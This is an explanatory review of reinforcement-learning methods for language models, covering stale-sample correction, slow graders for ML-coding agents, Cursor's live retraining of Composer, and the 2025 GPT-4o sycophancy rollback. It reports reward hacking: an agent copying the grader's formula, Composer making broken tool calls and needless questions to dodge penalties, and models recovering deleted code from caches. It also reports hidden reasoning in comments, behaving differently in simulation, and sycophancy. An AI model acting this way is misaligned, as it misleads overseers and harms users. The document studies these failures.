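Snapshot clipping kept the drop in score to a point or less with lag caps up to 8. A cap was still needed, because the score fell by about five points when lag had no limit. With ordinary clipping and a cap of 4, the model scored below the 29.3% it had scored before training. Fu and colleagues ran each setting once, so chance may explain why a cap of 4 did worse than a cap of 8.

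### Keeping more of the old answers

Clipping discards more tokens as the answers age, because the current model has drifted further from the one that wrote them. To find out whether the old answers or the clipping caused the loss of accuracy, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, removed clipping and trained a model on answers 256 updates old. At first the model learned better than it did with clipping, and sometimes matched a model trained on fresh answers, but then it collapsed. The old answers still contained useful information, and clipping had been removing much of it. In an earlier account of the work, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) reported that many of the discarded tokens come at points where the model was unsure what to write next, which are often the turning points of an argument.

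Their method, M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization), removes only the most extreme tokens. It takes the importance weight r of each token and computes

M₂ = average of (log r)²

over the batch. If the average is too high, the program masks outlying tokens until it falls below a threshold, for which Zheng and colleagues recommend 0.04. Suppose a batch of good answers has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 have a weight of 1.05 and ten have a weight of 10. The average is 0.055. Masking three of the ten brings it just below 0.04, and the other 997 tokens stay in the update. Ordinary clipping would stop all ten.

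M2PO reduced the share of clipped tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%. *Prosperity before Collapse* reports tests of M2PO on six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Training on answers that were all at least 256 updates old remained stable and matched the results of training on fresh answers.

Tian and colleagues went further and used each set of answers for 1,024 updates. When they widened the clipping range to between 0 and 5, they saw the same early gains and later collapse. They traced the collapse to answers with below-average scores. Each update makes the tokens in such an answer less likely, and after hundreds of updates on the same answers, some tokens have perhaps a ten-thousandth of their original probability. Removing these tokens from training didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that came after them did.

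GRPO gives each token only its own importance weight. A full correction would also multiply in the weights of all the earlier tokens, since the model has to write those first. Over thousands of tokens, that product becomes enormous or shrinks almost to zero, so GRPO leaves the earlier weights out. This causes a problem when a bad answer from an older version opens with a sentence that the current model would almost never write. Given that opening, a later word may be about as likely under the current model as under the older one, so its own weight is close to 1. Training keeps making that word less likely, even though the current model has almost no chance of reaching that point in the text. These updates can damage the model's other answers without correcting any mistake it would still make.

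Tian and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, drops a bad answer from the update as soon as one of its tokens becomes almost impossible. They compared it with standard GRPO, which uses each set of answers for 4 updates. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and total training time.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6%, 22.7 h | 18.3%, 19.3 h | 22.9%, 18.6 h |
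| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5%, 20.5 h | 25.5%, 13.3 h | 29.7%, 12.4 h |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3%, 23.7 h | 41.8%, 17.9 h | 48.0%, 18.1 h |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1%, 61.9 h | 60.2%, 54.5 h | 68.6%, 51.3 h |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3%, 58.2 h | 41.2%, 23.6 h | 48.2%, 25.9 h |

With ordinary clipping, all five models lost at least four points. μ-GRPO recovered the loss on four of them, but Qwen3-8B stayed two points behind standard GRPO. On a programming task, μ-GRPO took less than half as long as standard GRPO and scored 38.6%, compared with 39.3%. The model still needs some fresh answers. When Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for all 4,096 updates on answers from the original model, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 45.7%.

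*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) introduces MinPRO, a method that also takes the earlier tokens into account. In a test with very old answers, MinPRO beat M2PO by 1.4 points on an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO and two other common methods were highly unstable on such data.

Effective sample size can also help detect noisy gradients. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), very old answers produced a few huge importance weights, and a falling effective sample size reliably predicted the growing noise in the gradient. The paper's method adjusts the learning rate to the effective sample size, so training takes smaller steps when a batch contains less usable evidence.

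### Discarding surplus attempts

M2PO and μ-GRPO change how the model learns from old answers. Li and colleagues instead try to keep answers from getting old in the pool. Their method, PACE (Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness), sets a target size for the pool and discards a share of attempts equal to

(attempts in the pool − target) / attempts in the pool

If the pool holds 720 attempts and the target is 576, the share to discard is 20%. When the pool is at or below its target, PACE discards nothing, so the training program doesn't run out of data. PACE also smooths the share over time to avoid sudden changes.

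PACE must then choose which attempts to discard. The obvious choice is the oldest, but this could bias training toward short, easy problems. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, and longer answers pick up more generation lag. A filter based on age alone would remove them more often. (Slow graders can create a related bias toward actions that finish quickly.)

Li and colleagues found some evidence of this bias. When they discarded attempts by age alone, the model earned higher rewards late in training than one trained on fresh answers, but it scored lower on the test problems (39.2% against 41.1%). One would expect this if the training problems had become easier. In a separate check with a fixed model, questions that the model got wrong more often also had older attempts. Neither result proves that the filter removed hard problems, because they didn't directly compare the difficulty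 of the discarded and retained questions.

PACE reduces the risk by counting generation lag less when it seems harmless. Whenever the system loads new weights mid-answer, it checks how much the probabilities of the existing text have changed. If they have changed little compared with other recent answers, PACE mostly ignores the generation lag. It always counts waiting lag in full.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on six sets of competition problems. Qwen3-8B answered each problem in one go, and a 4-billion-parameter model could run code between reasoning steps.

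| Method | Single answer | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers only | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Parallel, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Discarding by age alone | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

For single answers, PACE performed as well as training on fresh answers while using 47% less processor time. Each update took 28 seconds, 2 seconds more than in parallel training with no filter. A version that ignored how long attempts had waited when choosing which to discard scored 36.2%, no better than using no filter. Most of the benefit for single answers therefore seems to depend on removing attempts that have waited too long.

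### Why studies disagree about harmless lag

Li and colleagues found that under ordinary training, a lag of up to 8 updates slowed learning at first, while Zheng and colleagues found no loss in performance at a lag of 256. Much of the difference, but not all, comes from M2PO, the method Zheng and colleagues used. When Li and colleagues tested M2PO themselves, it fell 2 points short of training on fresh answers in one task and 6 points in the other. Tian and colleagues used M2PO with 1,024 updates per set of answers, and on all five models it either beat standard GRPO or came within 1.4 points of it.

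The studies also measure lag differently. AReaL's cap is measured in training steps, each with several updates, so a cap of 8 allows a lag of more than 8 updates, though most attempts have a shorter lag than the cap allows. Song and colleagues' interval of 32 corresponds to an average lag of 15.5, and Zheng and colleagues' figure of 256 is a minimum.

Learning rates also matter, but Song and colleagues' stability limit doesn't carry over from one setup to another. They trained Qwen3-8B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with new weights every 16 updates, and the run collapsed at update 64. Li and colleagues trained the same model at the same peak rate for 300 updates, with a lag setting of 8, and report no collapse. They copied the weights after every update, used a slightly wider clipping range, and used 144 attempts per update, compared with 2,048 in Song and colleagues' study. Any of these differences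 could matter, and neither study varied them one at a time.

Reporting a model's best result during training can hide a later collapse. Tian and colleagues tested each model every 200 updates and reported the best result, and Li and colleagues reported the best result within 300 updates. Fu and colleagues reported results from the end of training, which is a stricter test, but Song and colleagues' results suggest that even a good final score may not last if training continues.

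The effect of lag depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Tian and colleagues generated one set of answers and trained on it with different batch sizes. The model reached 44.2% after 1,259 updates with smaller batches and 41.9% after 157 updates with larger ones. The smaller-batch run did better despite its greater lag because it made more updates from the same answers. When fresh answers take a lot of compute to generate, accepting more lag can be the better choice even if the model learns less from each old answer.

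The same lag in updates can mean very different delays in clock time. With an update every 26 seconds, 8 updates take about three and a half minutes and 256 take nearly two hours. If long answers stretch each update to 28 minutes, 8 updates take almost four hours and 256 take five days. A score that arrives a day late would be more than 3,000 updates old in the faster run and about 50 in the slower one.

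## Graders that take minutes or hours: agents that write machine-learning code

Checking a coding agent's work takes longer than checking a mathematics answer because the grader usually has to run the agent's program. If that program trains a machine-learning model, one score can take minutes or hours, depending on what the agent wrote. The agent's own training can then favor programs that finish quickly over programs that work well.

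### When a slow grader matters

A slow grader matters little if the attempts are much slower. Zeng and colleagues timed 7,680 attempts by an agent that repairs software. An attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it added 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the grader. Even the slowest grader took only 7.2% of the total time.

Developers can also reduce the time that grading adds to training by running it alongside other work. VeRL-Omni's *Async Reward for Diffusion Training* (2026) describes a system that trains image generators and grades each finished image while generating the rest. The system still updates the model only after the whole batch is done, so the overlap adds no policy lag.

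Overlapping helps much less when running a program takes longer than writing it. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 196 seconds per run on 60 machine-learning competition tasks. At that speed, an agent that runs its code 20 times in one attempt would wait over an hour. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) explain why adding hardware is an expensive remedy. A model can write many answers together on one graphics processor at little extra cost, but each program needs its own isolated workspace and machine time.

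### Why fast programs get more updates

Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. In each attempt, the agent wrote one program, and the reward was that program's score on test data. Many programs ran in parallel, and the agent soon wrote only ones that ran quickly.

Their explanation starts with the number of runs that finish in a period T. If action a has probability π(a | s) and takes time Δt, that number is roughly

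n = π(a | s) × T / Δt

Each finished run contributes A × ∇ log π(a | s) to the update, so the total contribution is

π(a | s) × (T / Δt) × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

A program that takes half as long gets twice the influence because the duration is in the denominator. The correction multiplies each run's contribution by its duration, Δt, which cancels the denominator. In practice, Yang and colleagues also divide by the average duration in the batch to avoid very large updates.

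Suppose an agent can write a one-minute program with an advantage of 0.2 or a sixty-minute program with an advantage of 0.8. The machines run for ten hours in total, five on each program.

| | One-minute program | Sixty-minute program |
|---|---|---|
| Finished runs | 300 | 5 |
| Runs × advantage | 60 | 4 |
| Runs × advantage × minutes | 60 | 240 |

Without the correction, the fast program gets 15 times as much reinforcement as the slow one, although the slow one has four times the advantage. The correction gives the slow program four times as much reinforcement as the fast one, but it makes the update noisier. Five of the 305 runs account for half the total weight, and the effective sample size is only about 20.

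The formula assumes that machines divide their time between the actions according to the policy's probabilities. If a machine instead draws a program at random, runs it to the end and then draws another, it will finish about ten programs of each kind in ten hours, and the slow program will already get four times the reinforcement. Multiplying by duration would raise that to 240 times. It would also penalize below-average slow programs 60 times as heavily as below-average fast ones.

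With machines that work this way, the bias arises because only runs that finish in time are counted. Yang and colleagues' algorithm starts a multiple of the 128 programs it needs and updates the model once 128 have finished. If it starts 256, half of them one-minute programs and half slow ones, the first batch will contain only one-minute programs. Duration weighting can't correct this, because the batch has no slow runs to weight. The system can keep the unfinished runs for later batches, which they will reach with some policy lag, or discard them, in which case the agent never learns from them.

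Developers of large models have seen the same skew at the start of training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two remedies: limiting how many attempts from each dataset run at once, and discarding some of the short attempts that return first. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that collects several batches' worth of attempts before the first update, sorts them by length into bins, and takes one from each bin so that every batch includes long attempts.

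### Results on Kaggle tasks

The clearest evidence of the bias comes from a task of predicting which requests for free pizza on an online forum succeeded. When the agent trained without the correction, the average run time of its programs fell to under a second. It settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and scored 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

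With duration weighting, the agent also found slower methods that scored higher. The gain was small, and the full system's best programs averaged 0.663 on this task, with a standard error of 0.011. Average run times still tended to fall, possibly because some bias remained or because the agent learned to write more efficient code.

Yang and colleagues tested the full system on 12 of the 75 tasks in MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions. They chose tasks for which the untrained model could write at least one valid program in 128 tries. Training took one to three days per task on eight graphics processors. They compared the small trained model with much larger models that used AIDE, a program that has a model revise its earlier solutions. On average, the small model did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% better than GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues report that it had the best score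 on eight tasks, but in their table it has the best score on only seven.

The comparison gave the small model an advantage. It was trained separately on each task with the test score as its reward, and its reported result was the best of 128 final programs as scored by the same grader. AIDE had to choose a solution without seeing test scores. The larger models are also old now. In *AceGRPO* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter model reached medal level on 51.5% of an easier set of MLE-bench tasks, comparable to GPT-5.2. That method trains on single steps instead of whole attempts, and picks the tasks the model can learn most from.

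Yang and colleagues also tested parts of their system separately. Asking the agent to improve an earlier program in half of its attempts gave better results on 10 of the 12 tasks, by 8% on average. Another part gave the agent credit for programs that failed partway.

### Partial credit from progress messages

A program that crashes while loading its data and one that saves a good answer in the wrong folder both get no test score. To tell them apart, Yang and colleagues had a second copy of the model insert up to seven progress messages into each program, such as "loaded data" and "trained model". A failed program gets −10, plus 0.1 for each message it prints. One that imports its packages, loads the data and then crashes gets −9.8, and one that completes every step except saving the answer gets −9.3. A valid program gets its real score, usually between −1 and 1.

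On the three tasks shown, average scores rose faster with partial credit. Without it, a larger share of training runs never produced a valid program.

If the agent inserted the messages itself, it could learn to print "trained model" without training anything. The second copy can't learn to do this, because training never changes its weights. But the agent could still earn credit by printing the same words in its own code, because the scoring program searches everything that appears on the screen. It would gain little, since a failed program with all seven messages still scores far below a valid one.

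Partial credit also can't stop an agent from exploiting the grader with a valid submission. One agent was asked to find the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment. Instead of using machine learning, it copied the scoring formula into its program and used it to search the test tweets for a good phrase.

Zhou and colleagues base most of their partial credit on results, so an agent can't earn that portion by printing a message. Out of a maximum reward of 1, a valid answer file earns 0.3, and beating the median competitor and the three medal thresholds earns up to another 0.6.

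### What a time limit removes

Most systems stop a program that runs too long and then have to score it. Counting it as a failure teaches the agent to avoid slow methods, including some that would have worked. Tian and Yang set a limit of 600 seconds for most of their Kaggle tasks but doubled it for four tasks where almost no honest attempt could finish in time.

Another option is to leave the attempt out of training. Zhou and colleagues do this when code runs for more than 90 seconds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that discards late attempts and keeps a group only if enough of its attempts finish. The agent then learns nothing from the late attempts, and the remaining ones may be unrepresentative. On software tasks, *Libra* (2026) found that failures were concentrated among the longest attempts.

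Suppose three of eight attempts succeed, one fails, and four run out of time but would have failed. The true average score is 0.375, so each success should have an advantage of 0.625. Dropping the four unfinished attempts raises the average to 0.75 and cuts that advantage to 0.25. The agent gets less reinforcement for its successes and no penalty for the four attempts it didn't finish.

Sometimes an unfinished run still provides a useful score. In one of Tian and Yang's tasks, the agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and the program regularly prints the model's error on held-out text. A run that hits the limit is scored on the last error printed. This gives the agent a reason to tamper with the printout, so the system rejects changes to the lines of code that print it, and a separate model checks for other violations.

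The best time limit also depends on whether the agent gets one attempt or many. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), the average attempt kept improving as the limit increased. But within a total of six hours of computing, longer runs leave time for fewer attempts, and the best result stopped improving once the limit reached about three hours.

### Getting a score sooner

Shrinking the dataset makes every run faster. Zhou and colleagues used language models to create 848 new tasks with 50 to 200 examples each, because changing the test sets of real competitions would have made the old medal thresholds meaningless. The smaller datasets cut the average run from 196 seconds to 14. After training on these tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model won medals in 6 of 22 real competitions, up from 3. A version trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions did nearly as well, with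 medals in 5. Tiny datasets may also teach an agent to avoid methods that need a lot of data.

Another approach is to test each idea briefly before running it in full. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had an agent run small pilot experiments and then predict which of two programs would lead to the better result. They excluded pairs with nearly equal results.

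| Time for pilot experiments | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the code) | 65–67% |
| 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| 4 hours | 84.0% |

Foster and colleagues used the pilots to choose which programs to run in full, and didn't train the agent on them. Most of the benefit came in the first five minutes of a pilot. With five-minute pilots, the agent matched in 15.5 hours what it otherwise achieved in 24. But shortcuts in the pilots can bias the choice of programs. Pilots on the full dataset predicted better than pilots on a sample. Predictions became much less accurate when the agent removed a program's learning-rate schedule or simplified its data augmentation (making altered copies of training examples), because good programs often depended on these features.

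Yang, Sarwar and colleagues replaced most runs with predictions. A language model reads each program and estimates its score. The system runs the programs for only about 10% of the groups and uses those results to correct the remaining predictions. For example, if programs with a predicted score of 0.8 average 0.6 when run, every prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.6. Training was three to four times faster and matched or beat training on real scores alone.

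The correction matters because a consistent error in the predictions leaves a performance gap that more training can't close. But the correction depends only on the predicted score, so if the predictor overrates complicated programs and underrates simple ones, a complicated program and a simple one with the same prediction still get the same corrected score.

### Whether speed should count

Duration weighting tries to make run time irrelevant. Tian and Yang instead charge the agent for time, using

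adjusted reward = score − ρ × run time

ρ is an estimate of the reward per unit of time that the agent could earn with its best current solutions. Suppose a one-minute program scores 0.5 and a sixty-minute program scores 0.9. If ρ is 0.01 per minute, the adjusted rewards are 0.49 and 0.30, so the fast program ranks higher. If ρ is 0.005 per minute, they are 0.495 and 0.60, and the order reverses.

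Under this rule, a program that crashes at once would receive almost no penalty for time and could outscore a genuine but slow attempt. Tian and Yang therefore treat every failure as if it had used the full time limit and add a penalty of 10.

On 22 Kaggle tasks, training that penalized long run times scored 19.2% higher on average than ordinary training within the same time limit, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. Sometimes the faster program was also more accurate. On a task that involved identifying who wrote a horror story, it took 5 seconds instead of 13 and had a lower error. Since the comparison was with training that ignores time, it doesn't show whether penalizing time works better than duration weighting. The choice depends partly on the goal, because a developer who needs one excellent model may accept a long run, while one with a fixed amount of computing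 time may prefer many short ones.

Other 2026 work changes what counts as one attempt or one action. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) learns from each attempt as soon as it finishes, without waiting for others at the same task, and limits the extra influence of long failures. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) trains research agents whose investigations vary widely in length. It treats the choice of each investigation as one action, however many experiments the investigation involves, and credits that choice with later improvements in the best score so far. A failed experiment that rules out a bad idea can still earn credit. The agents trained on approximate scores that took little compute, and their results on a separate final evaluation improved in all four research environments.

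## A coding assistant retrained every five hours on its users' reactions

A grader can run a program and check its output, but can't determine whether the person who asked for it will want to keep it. Developers train most coding agents in simulated environments, and as Jackson and colleagues point out, simulating a computer is much easier than simulating its user. Their company, Cursor, therefore also trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of people using it at work. By contrast, according to *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026), reinforcement-learning systems typically stop learning once they are in use, even though feedback such as the share of accepted suggestions keeps coming in.

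Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build in November. The accounts of live training predate the purchase.

### From one release to the next

Each cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to its users.
2. The editor records how they respond to the agent's work.
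3. Cursor's software turns these records, which cover billions of tokens, into rewards.
4. The training program computes new weights.
5. The new version goes through a set of tests.
6. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Cursor keeps the exact reward secret. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, declined to discuss it in an interview with Sequoia Capital, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. But Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two ways in which Cursor measures user reactions when it tests product changes. It tracks how much of the agent's code is still in the user's files after fixed intervals. It also uses a language model to read the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an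 error report.

The main test set is CursorBench. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that its tasks come from the company's own engineers, and that each pairs a request with the code the engineer eventually committed.

### Short cycles and large batches

Cursor wants a short cycle so that it can update the model often and still learn almost entirely from the current version. It avoids policy lag by updating far less often than simulated training does. A step of Composer 2's simulated training took 5 to 15 minutes, or roughly 100 to 290 steps a day. The live loop makes about five updates a day if it makes one per cycle, and Cassano says the processors sit idle much of the time. Jackson and colleagues accept fewer updates and idle processors partly because learning from older versions could push a behavior past the point where it still helps users.

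With so few updates, each one matters more, and user reactions are noisy. A programmer may delete good code because the plan changed. People also have different standards. Cursor reports that, in a study of its users, acceptance of the agent's code rose by about 6% for each standard deviation of experience.

Suppose that running the tests before finishing raises the chance that a user keeps an edit from 60% to 61%. With 1,000 tested edits and 1,000 untested ones, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so running the tests would look harmful about a third of the time. With 100,000 of each, the standard error is 0.22 points and the benefit is clear.

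Live use also provides only one attempt per request. In simulation, an agent can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the average score measures how hard the task is. Suppose users keep 90% of edits on easy requests and 30% on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A kept edit should have an advantage of 0.1 on an easy request and 0.7 on a hard one. A learner that uses only the overall average of 60% gives both an advantage of 0.4. These errors cancel over many requests, provided every attempt counts.

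### The earlier loop for code completion

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Composer's five hours also include training and testing, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, and users could judge a suggestion at a glance.

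In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward on average by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

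The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1%, so most of the benefit came from removing suggestions that users didn't want. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303.

### Results for Composer 1.5

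Cursor ran an A/B test of the live-trained Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The table compares the results with those of an earlier A/B test that Heule, Jia and Jain describe in *Improving agent with semantic search*. In that test, some users' agents had a tool for searching code by meaning.

| Measure | Live training | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edits kept | +2.28% | +0.3% |
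| Dissatisfied follow-ups | −3.13% | About −2.2% |
| Response time | −10.3% | Not reported |

Live training had the larger effect on both measures the two tests shared, although many requests in the other test didn't need a search. The improvements are small in absolute terms. If the changes are relative and 10% of users' follow-ups expressed dissatisfaction before, about 9.7% would afterward.

Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals or sample sizes. Chance is probably not the biggest problem, because so many people use the product. If users had kept 80% of edits before, about 4,000 independent edits in each group would be enough for the improvement to reach two standard errors. A more serious concern is that the company chose which results to publish about its own product and used measures of success that closely resemble the reactions it trains on. The share of edits kept can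 also rise because the agent avoids difficult edits, and the published results don't include the number of edits each version made.

All three measures are also short-term, and code that survives for a week can still cause problems months later. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 code contributions written with Claude Code, but treats it as an open question whether such acceptance leads to lasting quality.

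Users' satisfaction can also be a poor measure of whether a tool helped them. Fortune (2025) describes a study by METR, a nonprofit research group, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones, but the study shows that users can badly misjudge how a tool affects their speed.

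### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training produced two exploits that let Composer avoid penalties for bad work. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail.

The update formula suggests how training could make broken calls more likely even though it discarded them as examples. On the hard requests above, users keep 30% of edits, compared with 60% overall, so valid attempts have an average advantage of −0.3 and training makes them less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other outputs become more likely. These can include broken calls, since no example counts against them. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

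The second exploit arose because part of the reward was based on Composer's edits. A bad edit lowered the reward, but a clarifying question didn't, so Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward kept the habit from growing, and Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened.

Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but there it works as intended. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, whereas someone who has asked Composer for a change still needs it. One possible fix is to penalize questions. Under Tab's simplified reward, a penalty of 0.1 would make editing worthwhile whenever the chance of acceptance exceeded 15% instead of 25%. Cursor changed Composer's reward and the editing rate stabilized, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

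### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. They write that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users notice that their work isn't done. A higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but exploits arise exactly where it doesn't.

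Their own examples give the argument limited support. Cursor discovered the needless questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention user complaints. Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that had to rebuild deleted features during simulated training. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find both workarounds. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how monitoring during Composer 2's simulated training also showed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

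Users can even reward an exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They first trained a separate model to predict hearts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in how often users gave hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly for hearts.

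Han and colleagues then used the predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the predictions and by 28% with a larger one, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Optimizing too hard for hearts also made the chatbot repeat sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, which probably explains why the predictor scored goodbyes highly.

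*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes an argument similar to Cursor's, but for a video recommendation system. Training on real reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model's predictions. But a system that exploited people's attention would also raise watch time, so we can't tell from watch time whether this one does.

Cassano says that models can sometimes recognize a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Training on real sessions removes that difference. It also gives developers measures, such as complaints or cancelled subscriptions, that they can leave out of the reward and use as an independent check. But users have to put up with an exploit until someone notices it.

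Frequent releases can hide a gradual decline. Suppose each version makes 1% fewer edits than the last. A test against the previous version might miss such a small change, but with a release every five hours, the editing rate would fall by 29% in a week. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one would make the trend visible.

### When tasks take longer

Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer, but they expect it to be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of one edit.

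Long tasks are hard to fit into a short cycle. Suppose Cursor collects reactions for four hours before each update. About 88% of half-hour tasks would finish in time, but only 25% of three-hour tasks would, because any task begun too late to finish would miss the cutoff. Training would then favor short tasks, much as it favors fast programs when a batch closes before slow ones finish. Cursor could save the late results for a later update and accept some policy lag, or it could lengthen the cycle. Cassano expects to lengthen the cycle, but when he was interviewed, his team was still trying to shorten it while working out the right training settings.

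Judging only the finished result also makes it harder to tell which step was responsible. A single call to a nonexistent tool barely affects the reward for an attempt with hundreds of valid calls. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and computed the model's new next-word probabilities. It then trained the model to match those probabilities without the hint. This corrects the one step, while the overall reward still trains the rest of the attempt.

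Users' messages can provide such hints. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the model is given the user's follow-up message and recomputes the probabilities for its earlier response. Training uses the difference between the original and recomputed probabilities, so it needs neither ratings nor a second attempt at the request. A follow-up such as "you changed the wrong file" is more informative than a record that the user deleted the edit, but the method still has to wait for the user to reply.

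Testing before release will also take longer. Jain notes that CursorBench tasks still fit within a single session and that Cursor plans to adapt the tests to long-running agents. Even if the tasks run in parallel, testing takes at least as long as the longest task, so a single six-hour task would rule out a five-hour cycle.

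## Quick ratings against later consequences: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

A programmer can often tell within an hour whether an assistant's code works. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job can rate the answer in seconds, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

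### From release to withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

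Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user posing as someone with an eating disorder.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

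An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and an agreeable one 0.6, while a new signal gives them 0.7 and 0.9. If the new signal has 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.66. But if a second new signal has the same bias and also gets 20%, the agreeable answer rises to 0.72 and training starts to favor it.

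Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. OpenAI released the model based on the test results despite the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong decision.

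Like Cursor's, the A/B test was a weak check on the new reward, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it had released the model anyway, but it was less sure what had caused the sycophancy. In the first of two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later it gave a longer explanation, which it called an early assessment. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the shift larger. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post describes retraining the model without the new reward based on user ratings,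 which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

It is also unclear how much the delay between ratings and consequences mattered. The flattery was visible in the conversations, and OpenAI recognized it within three days. A sycophancy test might have caught it before the update was released and anyone acted on its bad advice. Quick ratings can't capture slower harms, such as a decision that someone regrets months later, and OpenAI reported no measurements of them.

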